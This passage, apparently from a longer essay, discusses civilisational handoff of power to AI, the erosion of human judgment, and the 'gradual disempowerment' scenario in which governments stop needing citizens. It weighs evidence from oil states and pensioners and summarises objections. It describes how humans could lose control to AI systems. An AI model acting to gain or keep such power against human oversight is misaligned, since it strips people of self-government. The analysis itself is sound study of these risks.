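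AIs might also give power back voluntarily. The essay *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that they might decide the handoff was a mistake because too few people had agreed to it, or might have resolved the emergency that led to it. They might be unable to ensure they would stay trustworthy as they became more capable, or they might notice that their own values had gone wrong and be honest enough to step down. The essay therefore recommends that people keep their decision-making institutions in the meantime. It expects people to be busy after a handoff, because the AIs would consult them about their values and about subjects the AIs had not yet mastered.

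A reader commenting on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that keeping the institutions would not be enough. People can judge difficult work because they have done similar work, and commenting on an AI's plan is not the same as making one. The AIs would first take over the most demanding decisions, the ones that teach people judgment. The decline would be hard to notice because reviewers can sound competent long after they have lost the ability to do the work. The better the AIs governed, the more it would look like a waste of money to train people who could replace them.

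Airlines face a smaller version of this problem. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken a pilot's ability to recover the aircraft in an emergency. But pilots can practice in a simulator, where mistakes kill nobody. It is much harder to see how a country could practice running its budget or foreign policy without giving its citizens real decisions to make. For people born 60 years after a handoff to be able to reverse it, earlier generations will have to keep making some important decisions themselves, and accept that they will sometimes decide less well than an AI would.

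### How self-rule could lapse without a decision

Adelstein expects that even a gradual handoff would require some definite choices, such as giving AIs control of the legal system. Jan Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control without making such a choice. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need citizens to work, pay taxes and staff the state, and that AI could remove this need.

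In rich countries, taxes on personal income and payrolls bring in roughly half of all tax revenue, so a long general strike would be a disaster for the government as well as for employers. If AI did nearly all the work, and most revenue came from the companies that owned it, a strike would cost the government very little. If machines also did the policing, there would be no officers who might refuse to break up a protest. Elections could continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to suggest and draft laws and to interpret existing ones. Each step could be sensible in itself, because a minister who refused the help would get worse results than her rivals. Similar changes in the economy and culture would reinforce the process, as people lost their wages and AI produced more of what they read and watched.

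States funded largely by oil are a partial test of this idea, since they also depend less on their citizens' taxes. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found that countries that relied heavily on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over a longer period and found that increasing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered a major oil field in 1969, and it has remained one. Norwegians still work and pay taxes, however, so their experience shows only that a democracy can survive depending less on its citizens.

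Pensioners also pose a problem for the theory. Most of them no longer work, none of them fight, and many receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians court them because they vote. So votes can protect people whose labor nobody needs, provided that whoever controls the police and the army respects election results. But votes might not be enough if everyone were in the pensioners' position, with no working relatives or sympathetic soldiers to back them up.

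*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people without wages would still own capital, and that governments could tax whatever AIs earned. It also asks why the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power if AIs did what their owners wanted and truthful AI advisers could tell them what was happening. It estimates that the disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

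That is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it does little to show that self-government would survive. A citizen with no influence over the few dozen people in charge has no more share in governing than one ruled by machines. On Kolodny's account she may be worse off, because she has human superiors. Taxing AI companies could make her rich, but she could count on this only if citizens still controlled the government that collected the taxes.

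Others doubt that people would put up with gradual disempowerment for so long. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, so society slides toward disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives, and that this could change the course of events. A bank can similarly fail because enough depositors expect it to and withdraw their money.

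Kulveit and colleagues probably do underestimate resistance in the early stages, while governments still need people's work and cooperation, but people who resist later would have less to bargain with. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving the problem until it starts to appear, since a gradual process gives people time to understand it and AI could help them respond. But if the process weakens people's ability to respond, those who see the problem most clearly may be least able to do anything about it. The generation before them would then have failed them by not acting while it still had leverage, even if it never decided to give up self-government. The annual reports on democratic control that Thompson proposed would be most useful during a slow loss like this, because each year's change might seem too small to protest.
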